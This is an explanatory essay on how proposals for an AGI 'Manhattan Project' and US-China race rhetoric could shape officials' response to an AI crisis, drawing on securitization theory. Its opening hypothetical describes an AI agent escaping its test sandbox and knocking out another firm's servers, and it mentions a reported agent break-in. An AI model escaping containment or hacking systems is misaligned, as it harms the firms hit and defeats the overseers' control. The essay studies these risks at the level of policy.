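# How calls for an AGI Manhattan Project could shape the response to an AI crisis

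## Why calls for an AGI Manhattan Project matter before any disaster

Calls for an "AGI Manhattan Project" are proposals that the United States government should drive the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as it once drove the building of the atomic bomb. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security effects of trade with China. Such a proposal can matter even if no government adopts it, because it also presents AI as a contest with China that the United States must not lose. This view was available before any serious AI accident, and it may affect how officials interpret one when it comes.

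Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, gets out of the sealed environment in which an American company is testing it. It breaks into another firm's servers and puts them out of action for two days before engineers shut it down. One official in Washington concludes that the companies cannot control what they are building and that the work must slow down. A colleague reads the same briefing and concludes that the United States had better master this power before China does. They agree about everything that happened. (A real case came close in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

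More facts about the break-in may not get the two to agree, because the same facts support both conclusions. The more skilled the agent was, the more alarming its escape looks and the more valuable its skill. So something besides the incident has to decide which conclusion an official reaches. It could be the official's job or party, or who briefs them first. It could also be a frame, a ready-made view of what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. When a bank fails, for example, some people blame fraud and want prison sentences, while others blame lax supervision and want new rules. Both frames existed long before the bank got into trouble.

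The hypothesis is that frames already in circulation strongly influence how people interpret an incident and respond to it. It would be wrong if people who started from different frames drew the same lesson from the same incident, or if the number of deaths and the technical cause predicted the response better than the earlier talk did. The hypothesis is most plausible in a crisis, when leaders face a serious threat and have to act fast without yet knowing what is going on. Few people work out a new interpretation under those conditions.

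On the *race reading* of an AI incident, the main danger is that a rival state gets ahead, while on the *control reading* it is that nobody can reliably control the systems, whichever country owns them. Prominent people raised both concerns in September 2026, during a general debate about AI safety laws. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, which Johnson called "a threat to every single American." At the time, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for development to slow down.

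Real positions don't fit neatly under the two labels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they could slow down without falling behind, which combines parts of both readings. Many incidents get neither reading, because the company fixes the fault and the public forgets about it.

The idea of an AI race was already familiar in Washington before any disaster. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an "open secret" there to Transformer for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and by late September 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons had prevailed over dozens of others. This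 is good evidence that the language was widespread, but weaker evidence that it determined anyone's decisions. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. A call for a Manhattan Project looks like a *securitizing move*, an attempt to start this process, which succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim.

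### AGI, loss of control and misuse

Definitions of AGI differ in their details. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived.

The reason to race for AGI is that it might soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. AI research is itself cognitive work, so a system that does it well could help build a better system, which would be better still at building the next. If this cycle ran quickly enough, a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close, and some writers think the winner could dominate the world. Whether the cycle would run that fast is disputed, since new ideas still have to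 pass through factories and procurement offices. But a government could fear coming second even if it wasn't sure the cycle would run that fast.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. The first two, that the United States loses or that the race sets off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which they call new, is that people lose control of the AI altogether, in which case it hardly matters who built it.

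The phrase "loss of control" covers very different events. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of a summit of governments, gives the strictest common definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, complained that the term remains "poorly defined to date." The loosest usage includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules.

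The runaway agent in the example fails the strict test because engineers shut it down, but it arguably passes the European one because nobody was directing it for two days. Officials can therefore call the episode a "loss of control" or a "security breach," whichever they prefer, in good faith.

In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and uses the AI as a tool, as when a criminal has it write an extortion letter or find a hole in a hospital's network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. According to the report, loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that allows it to do so. The categories can overlap, because a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape its overseers.

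The choice between the readings depends largely on whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. If it is misuse, it makes sense for a government to keep the technology away from people who would misuse it and to have the best version itself, so the race reading follows fairly easily. If it is loss of control, building AGI first does not help, and hurrying probably makes things worse. In the first days after an incident, investigators may not know which danger they face. An AI agent that breaks into a network could be acting on its own, under the control of a criminal who hijacked it, or for a foreign intelligence service.

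### The original Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American program, run with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It began out of fear of a rival, Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, both refugees from Europe, warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany could be working on one. For most of the war the project's scientists and administrators firmly believed they were in a race, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. They had very little evidence. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs could be falling on America in 1943. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had started earlier, and had no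 intelligence to support the estimate. That same month Roosevelt approved the money to start building.

Early on, Szilard persuaded American physicists to stop publishing their results, so German researchers never learned from the open literature that they had wrongly ruled out graphite, a cheap material for building a reactor. The Army dropped the cover name "Development of Substitute Materials" for its part of the work because it might make people curious, and named the new district after Manhattan, where the Army had an office. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) puts its share of the American economy in 1944 at 0.4 percent.

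By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never built up an industrial program. British intelligence had concluded as much by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not treat the conclusion as final while any other possibility remained. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found strong evidence that the German work had never gone beyond research, and in April 1945 the Allies seized most of the German uranium. The Manhattan Project continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory after it became clear that there was no race with Germany. Germany surrendered in May, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no significant bomb program.

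The history supports only a narrow claim, that fear of a rival justified starting the Manhattan Project and that the project continued after that fear had gone. The United States learned of the German failure gradually and was still at war with Japan. The Department of Energy's historians also stress that in the early years nobody could have known who would win.

A call for an AGI Manhattan Project carries over some features of the original. The first is a rival, since without one the project would just be a large research budget. The call also implies government money on a wartime scale, priority over other uses of that money, and usually some secrecy. It may also imply a willingness to take risks. Several of the original project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*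 (2025). Its leaders also went ahead with the first test despite a supposed small chance that it would set the atmosphere on fire. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the same history, concludes that the lesson for AGI is to find out whether the race is real. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that the rhetoric has moved toward racing but do not think the United States and China are in a race to AGI.

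Other parts of the analogy fit badly. War on the Rocks points out that governments lock nuclear weapons away, whereas AI companies make money by getting their products to as many people as possible. The funding is also largely private so far, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. Nor would a government project have to mean haste. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it might make a halt easier because there would be fewer developers to coordinate, but also warns that it could provoke China into joining the race or into sabotage. Still, few people who hear "Manhattan Project" are likely to think of it as a way to make halting easier.

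### The expectation that a disaster would teach caution

Many people who worry about AI expect instead that a bad enough accident would be enough to persuade people to act. They speak of a *warning shot*, an incident short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger. In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. In the fuller version of the remark in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the executive did not expect governments to step in before such a disaster, and feared that the alternative was something bigger and irreversible. Asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, Russell suggested a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or locks up its banks for weeks. The executive's remark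 is secondhand, and at most it shows what one executive believes about governments.

The belief does have a decent argument behind it. Until an accident happens, the case for caution rests on predictions, which are easy to dismiss. An accident leaves victims and angry voters, and gives engineers an actual failure to study. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, gives two examples of disasters that led to safety improvements. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to a stretch of worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. American regulators also investigate every plane crash, and have made fatal ones extremely rare.

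The website's conclusion about what accidents teach is gloomier. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft part by part, and nobody understands a large AI model that way. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials already wanted gone. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against plagues. The website argues for acting now instead of waiting for an accident, and playing down what accidents teach helps that case, but the Iraq example is still hard to dismiss.

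Apollo 1 is also a less reassuring example than it seems, because NASA learned from the fire how to build a safer capsule but did not decide to stop racing the Soviet Union. An AI company could learn just as much from an escaped agent, build a stronger test environment and go on as fast as before.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. According to Gilman, in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 three days after release, because it had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

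The rival accounts predict different reactions from the two officials briefed on the two-day outage. If disasters teach caution by themselves, both officials should leave the briefing more inclined to slow down, and a worse accident should strengthen that inclination. If their reactions depend mostly on the frames they bring to the briefing, each will leave more certain of what they already thought, and a worse accident may only widen their disagreement.

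## What the 2024 commission and others proposed, and on what grounds

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) officially endorsed the race reading on November 19, 2024, in its annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission can only advise Congress, but others had made similar proposals that year, and their reasons show how much they had considered the possibility that nobody could control the result.

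### The Commission's first recommendation

The recommendation is only a few sentences long and lists two actions. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the money to pay leading AI, cloud and data center companies to pursue AGI. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest US defense priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. The Commission did not define the ecosystem, which might cover anything from advanced chips to the transformers that connect a data center to the power grid.

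The Commission named no budget or deadline for the program, and no agency to run it. It also said nothing about testing the systems for safety, or about what to do if the engineers could not control what they had built. Its next recommendation, on cheap parcels from China, is much more specific, citing the section of the 1930 tariff law that Congress should change and the $800 limit below which goods enter duty-free.

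Even the goal is unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. (The version on the Commission's website, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" instead of "surpass," presumably a slip.) The ambiguity matters because somebody has to decide when a crash program (a government-funded project that takes priority over other uses of money, people and materials) has reached its goal. Stopping at human level would be very different from continuing until the system beat everyone at everything, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

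Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the 12 commissioners, all of whom voted for the report. But the vote covered all 32 recommendations, on subjects from Chinese batteries to export licenses. The commissioners also agreed on the ten most important recommendations, and the AGI program is first on that list, but the Commission did not explain the order. The vote therefore shows that no commissioner objected to the program strongly enough to oppose the report, but it is weaker evidence that all 12 thought AGI the most urgent matter between the United States and China.

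### The evidence that China is racing

The recommendation makes most sense if China is also trying to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the military.

The summary and key findings of the report's chapter on emerging technologies, the natural place for the evidence, don't mention AGI. In them, the Commission describes rapid Chinese progress in AI and lists military uses that China is developing, such as unmanned vehicles and faster decision-making. It also describes China's success in AI as mixed. The United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and the models themselves, while each country had some advantages in data.

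The recommendation rests instead on a general argument about being first. The Commission expected whichever country led in key technologies to tip the balance of power in its favor, particularly where the first mover gains a lasting advantage. If AGI is such a technology, coming second would put a country at a lasting disadvantage, whether or not its rival is hurrying. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns how valuable AGI would be to the country that had it, so it isn't evidence that China is trying to get there first.

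Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the politics of AI, made this criticism on the day the report came out. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race for it, and concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. Lovely also looked at the 2017 AI plan from China's State Council, which sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its target for the industry's size was only a little above what market forecasters already expected in 2024, so it reads like ordinary industrial policy. Lovely also listed technical errors. The Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company.

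The missing evidence is a more serious problem than the errors, which are embarrassing but don't show that the Commission was wrong about China. One critic replied that a 2017 plan was little evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024, because almost everyone had changed their minds about AI since then. Lovely accepted that the plan was not the best guide, but thought it significant that a commission looking for evidence that China was racing toward AGI had not produced any. That inference is fair, but the Commission also receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so it might have had evidence it could not publish.

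Later evidence, some of it from the Commission's own staff, mostly supports Lovely's account of China's official aims. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) distinguished AGI from "general AI," the broadly capable technology that Chinese policy documents describe, whose purposes include raising factory productivity. The two are easily confused because translators use both for the same Chinese term. Luong described a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, freely downloadable models through the economy and improving them through use, rather than relying on a single breakthrough. Luong left open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because American export controls left it short of chips. In a June 2026 press release, the Commission repeated that the United States and China had "fundamentally different theories" of how to lead in AI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, said more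 bluntly in testimony to a House committee that April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Spending also looks lopsided for a race. According to Luong, four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers for AI, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. (Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion.) The largest American training run that Luong lists used roughly 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. But a country that badly wanted AGI and could not buy enough chips might have similar figures, so they are better evidence of China's means than of how much it wants AGI.

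None of this proves that China is not racing. Some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was the company's foremost goal. Chinese laboratories were also close enough behind American ones that they might reach AGI even if the government never made it a national objective. That is a good reason for Washington to watch them, but it is a weaker reason for an American crash program than a Chinese crash program would be, and Helberg made the stronger claim to Reuters.

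### How a question about losing control got an answer about China

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who came up with the proposal, discussed it with Axios in February 2025 alongside fellow commissioner Randall Schriver. When the interviewer asked whether people could lose control of AGI and how the Commission had taken that danger into account, Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He said he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government, then acknowledged that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront.

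The interviewer had asked whether anyone could control AGI, and Kuiken answered by saying which government should have it. The question was about the case where even the owner can't control AGI, and it hardly matters who built it. Kuiken's answer leaves this case out because it assumes that owning AGI means controlling it, much as owning a bomb means being able to decide when to drop it. The only danger left is then that the wrong government builds AGI first, and the remedy for that is to build it faster.

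Acknowledging the risks "along the way" does little to change this, because it treats loss of control as a problem to handle during the program, when the question was partly whether to have such a program at all.

A better argument for the same conclusion would address the risk of losing control. If China will build AGI whatever the United States does, and an American program would be more careful than a Chinese one, then an American lead would reduce that risk as well as the risk of Chinese dominance. But this argument assumes that China is close to AGI and that Americans would stay careful while hurrying, and Kuiken defended neither assumption. Axios edited and condensed the conversation, and a few spoken sentences may not fully represent what Kuiken thinks. However, the recommendation itself doesn't mention control either.

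An official could give the same answer after an accident. If asked about the runaway agent and the two-day outage, the official could reply that it was better for the United States to have this capability than for China to have it. That reply does not depend on what the agent did, so the official could give it before reading the technical report.

Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, responded similarly when Axios asked whether the government should regulate the technology more firmly if it was going to race toward AGI. Schriver thought the new administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation. Schriver was not worried for the moment, and would worry more if the United States were complacent while "China surged ahead."

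Kuiken also explained why the country should not wait for better evidence. Asked whether the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the matter more urgent, Kuiken recalled telling the other commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and that they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that China had moved ahead. This suggests that secret evidence of a Chinese race was not the main ground for the proposal, because someone with such evidence would have less need for the assumption.

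Assuming that China is further along than it appears is sensible in general, because intelligence agencies do miss things. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American analysts thought most likely, and a government that plans only for what its spies have confirmed will sometimes be surprised. But when the assumption is used as a reason to race, no discovery could count against it, because the United States should then race whether or not its agencies find a Chinese AGI program. Arthur Compton used the same kind of reasoning when he warned about German bombs in 1942, though he had more excuse because the country was at war.

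Kuiken also applied the assumption to only one of the two dangers. A person could also argue that Americans should expect AI systems to surprise them at any time, and should not rely on the companies to report that they had lost control of a model. That would be a reason to go slower. If the advice to expect the worst applies to both dangers, it can't determine how fast to go, and somebody has to judge which surprise is more likely and which would do more harm. The Commission did not publish such a judgment.

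### Aschenbrenner, the draft order and Gladstone AI

Five months before the Commission's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that automated AI research could soon turn it into superintelligence, and that the country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He also argued that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He predicted that the government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps by working with the companies much as the Pentagon works with weapons manufacturers.

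Aschenbrenner also expected fear of AI's capabilities to set the project off. He predicted that officials would become scared as AI gained abilities such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or hacking into critical systems without human help. People in the Pentagon and Congress would then start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Others hope that a warning shot like this would lead to caution, but Aschenbrenner expected it to lead to the project. His prediction closely matches the hypothesis that existing frames shape the response to an incident, but it isn't independent evidence for that hypothesis, because he wanted the project to happen and was trying to persuade people that it would.

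Unlike Kuiken, Aschenbrenner addressed the problem of control directly. Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the essays describe the problem as unsolved and a failure as potentially catastrophic. They propose an answer that resembles Dario Amodei's. With a lead of two years instead of two months, the United States would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. This is a better argument than Kuiken's. Its weakness is that the government would have to give up part of a hard-won lead just when the lead seemed most valuable. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because it continued after the German threat had ended.

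In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had drafted an executive order to start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, not AGI in particular. The draft also called for an immediate review of regulations the allies considered burdensome, and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Post linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, which said the document was not its official position.

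Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on what such a project would need to succeed, in April 2025. A year earlier, in a study commissioned by the State Department, Gladstone had warned that advanced AI might escape human control and had proposed legal limits on the computing power companies could use to train it. After interviewing more than a hundred specialists for the 2025 report, Gladstone concluded that American data centers were highly vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage, and that many of their essential parts came from China. It warned that a project that ignored these problems might end up building superintelligence for the Chinese government. Gladstone also wanted the project to plan from the start for containing a system its builders could not control, and to prevent a few people inside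 it from gaining too much power.

Lawmakers often spoke of a race but rarely proposed a plan for an AGI program. Senator Ted Cruz chaired a May 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" and argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation. Wanting to beat China evidently did not keep other members from worrying about how to control AI. At a June hearing on why American AI must lead, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, announced a bill to require that AGI follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

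The table compares the main proposals, with Cruz as an example of a lawmaker who wanted to race without a government program.

| Proposal | Threat | Thing protected | Measure | Urgency | Expected trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China builds or steals superintelligence; people fail to control it | The United States and the "free world" | Locked-down laboratories, then a government project | AGI plausible by 2027 | Frightening capabilities alarm Washington |
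| Trump allies' draft, July 2024 | Foreign adversaries; burdensome regulation | American military and technological strength | Several military projects, lighter regulation, evaluation led by industry | Immediate review of regulations | A new president |
| USCC, November 2024 | China gets AGI first | American economic and military leadership | Multiyear contracts with companies, DX rating | No date, but Kuiken wanted to act before any proof of a Chinese lead | None |
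| Gladstone AI, April 2025 | Chinese spying and sabotage; loss of control | American security and democratic control of the technology | Secure sites and supply chains, plans for containment | Existing data centers are already exposed | None |
| Cruz, May 2025 | China wins because the United States overregulates | American leadership in AI | Faster innovation, light regulation | The race is already under way | None |

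Every proposal in the table mentions a foreign rival. Only two also mention loss of control, and both still plan to build the technology. The proposals differ most in what they would have the government do. The phrase "Manhattan Project" covered contracts with private companies in one case and cuts to regulation in another, and Gladstone's version would have needed heavily guarded sites that did not yet exist. Officials who agreed on the phrase after an accident would therefore already agree about the rival, but they might still argue for months about the program.

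Only Aschenbrenner's proposal depends on something happening first. The other four present the danger as already serious enough to justify action, so the programs they recommend could start without an incident, though one could provide a useful occasion. None of the five includes a condition under which an incident would be a reason to stop. Gladstone's comes closest because it includes a plan for containment, which implies that the project might need to shut something down.

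### What became of the recommendation

A year later the Commission published 28 new recommendations. The public ones in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) include no program to acquire AGI. The eighth concerns competition with China in advanced technology, but the Commission put its content in a classified annex, so it could be a revised AGI program or something else.

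The reasoning behind the 2024 proposal did reappear in a proposal about quantum computing. The Commission asked Congress to adopt a national goal, called "Quantum First," of gaining a decisive US advantage in the field by 2030. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that ordinary computers can't, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The Commission said it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build such a machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work. It also said that being first could have irreversible consequences.

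The Commission made the same assumption about quantum computing in an official document that Kuiken made about AGI, and openly labeled it a presumption. It suits quantum computing better, because any government with a machine that could read other countries' secret messages would hide it. The machine would lose much of its value once those countries changed their codes. A lack of visible evidence therefore means less for quantum computing than for AI, where China's leading laboratories publish their best models for anyone to download. But the presumption has the same problem in both cases, because if China's best work is hidden, finding nothing is no reason to relax.

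The Commission's other technology proposals of 2025 were more conventional. It wanted American companies to rent China remote access to the most advanced AI chips instead of selling the chips, so that the government could monitor how Chinese customers used them. It also called for a task force on robots and other autonomous machines, and warned that without immediate action the United States would give up an advantage it might never recover.

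By the time the Commission presented USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, 2026, its chair was Schriver and its vice chair was Kuiken, both of whom had publicly defended the AGI program it had proposed. The report's technology chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the 30 recommendations include requiring independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone can use Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

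Neither Radio Free Asia nor a summary on a Taiwanese news site, 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), mentions an AGI program. A short article about 30 recommendations will leave some out, so the proposal may still be in the report. But a reporter would be unlikely to skip a second call for a Manhattan Project, so the commission probably did not repeat it.

Kuiken's emphasis seems to have shifted too. In August 2026, after the Commission published a study of how China collects and uses data, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), on the Chinese news site 观察者网, quoted Kuiken, in Chinese, calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation." Kuiken was talking about that study, and may have meant only that this was its most important proposal.

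In November 2026, House Republican chairmen also raised a different problem, warning in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that Chinese open-weight models were spreading through the American economy because they were cheap and good enough. They compared the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress had called it a threat, and which later cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. The first group of recommendations calls for an American alternative to the Chinese models, and the others include finding out where those models are running and punishing the illicit copying of American ones. None of the headings mentions AGI. The chairmen were as worried about China as the Commission had been in 2024, but the Huawei comparison focuses attention on dependence on a rival's products, rather than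 on the single decisive invention that the atomic bomb comparison suggests.

Congress did not create the program the Commission proposed, but parts of the idea survived in weaker forms. The defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study and prepare for AGI. The Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

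It is not clear why the Commission dropped its first recommendation, if it did. Private companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so the case for adding public money may have looked weaker than in 2024. The proposal may instead have moved into the classified annex. The Commission may also have changed its mind about what China was doing, which would fit Luong's paper and the new interest in cheap models and data. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, the Commission found in 2026 that China still had far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls. On that finding, China still lacked the chips it would need to win a race with the United States.

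## Whether the proposals already count as securitization

Congress did not create the program the Commission asked for, but officials may have come to see AGI as a matter of national survival anyway. If so, they would already be convinced when an accident happened. Otherwise, a few commissioners and essayists would still have to persuade them, possibly in the middle of the crisis. Securitization theory is meant to distinguish these two situations.

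Traditional theories of international politics treat threats as facts that a government either notices or misses. Securitization theorists think an issue becomes a security matter when a speaker and an audience agree to treat it as one. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a pseudonymous essay on AI risk, illustrates the difference. Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens a year. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbor would seriously consider bombing the launch site, even though the missile killed fewer. Calling an issue securitized means that somebody's account of the danger persuaded people, and that account may also be true.

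### The conditions in the 1998 theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In securitization, a speaker with enough standing declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object (the thing to be protected, such as a nation) and claims that the danger justifies measures outside normal politics. The relevant audience then accepts this claim. Wæver had already described security as a "speech act" in *On Security* (1995), meaning that calling something a security matter is itself an action, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

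The Commission has the standing because Congress created it to give this kind of advice. Aschenbrenner had less standing, and Deogin called him "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm," but thought his essays could still influence people with more authority.

The Commission's case that survival is at stake is weaker than its language suggests. It feared a lasting disadvantage, which would be serious, but countries do survive the loss of a lead. Aschenbrenner came much closer to describing a threat to survival. Deogin found seven uses of the word "existential" in *Situational Awareness*, of which three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly meant the danger that AI poses to humanity. Both proposals have an obvious referent object. The Commission's is American leadership, and Aschenbrenner's is the United States and the "free world".

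The two actions the Commission listed are fairly ordinary, although the name "Manhattan Project" suggests extraordinary measures. Governments routinely sign multiyear contracts, and the DX rating is an existing legal power. Aschenbrenner's locked-down government project would depart much further from normal politics.

A securitizing move becomes a completed securitization when an audience accepts it, but acceptance is the vaguest part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, point out that the 1998 book's definition requires only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible to justify, even if the government never adopts them. Congress's failure to fund the program is therefore evidence against acceptance, but not conclusive evidence. Another scholar in the review suggests looking for a change in policy, but then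 it's unclear how large the change must be. The Pentagon's new steering committee on AGI is a change, but a very small one compared with a crash program.

The answer also depends on whose acceptance counts. The review distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, using Britain's 2003 decision to invade Iraq as an example. Tony Blair never won over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. The AGI proposals were in nearly the opposite position, because senior officials such as Energy Secretary Chris Wright borrowed the Manhattan Project's name but no legislature voted for the program.

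Some experts rejected the whole idea, including Lindsay, who teaches international affairs at Georgia Tech. Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) argued that AI companies, defense contractors and military purchasing offices all profit from exaggerating the threat of a rival's superintelligence. It called this kind of hype "securitization", a looser use of the word than the 1998 definition. It also put the chance of AGI by 2030, or even 2041, at about zero, which now looks far too confident. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a company can profit from a threat whether or not it is real.

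By the 1998 conditions, the AGI proposals were securitizing moves but not full securitization, because their audience liked the language but had not agreed to the extraordinary measures. Aschenbrenner's proposal was a purer example of a securitizing move than the Commission's.

### Context and routine

Thierry Balzacq, who co-wrote the review, objects that the original theory puts too much weight on the speech itself. He argues that speakers persuade with analogies, images and policy tools that already mean something to the audience, so the same words can work in one setting and fail in another. "Manhattan Project" is such an analogy, and it suits an American audience that remembers the original as a success. The setting also helped, if Samm Sacks was right about how much people can get done in Washington by saying "China", and the commission would have failed to persuade its audience with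 the same warning about a friendly country such as Canada.

McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, similarly complained that the framework concentrates on what dominant actors say and on the moment when they intervene. Someone who studied only the Commission's November 2024 announcement would miss years of earlier talk about competition with China, which may have prepared the audience more than the announcement did.

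Other critics look at what officials do every day. Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts can turn something into a security matter by handling it as one, without anyone giving a speech. Balzacq and colleagues describe research on how such professionals in Europe came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, which crowded out other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of social inequality. Shared databases contributed to this, because each new connection between them drew more officials into security work.

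Routines like these can institutionalize a securitization, so that nobody has to argue for it again. In military defense, the clearest case, generals don't have to persuade Congress every year that a foreign attack would endanger the country, only that they need the money. Technological rivalry with China was partly institutionalized by 2024. The Commission itself reported on China every year, and the government already had export controls on advanced chips, but almost nothing comparable existed for AGI.

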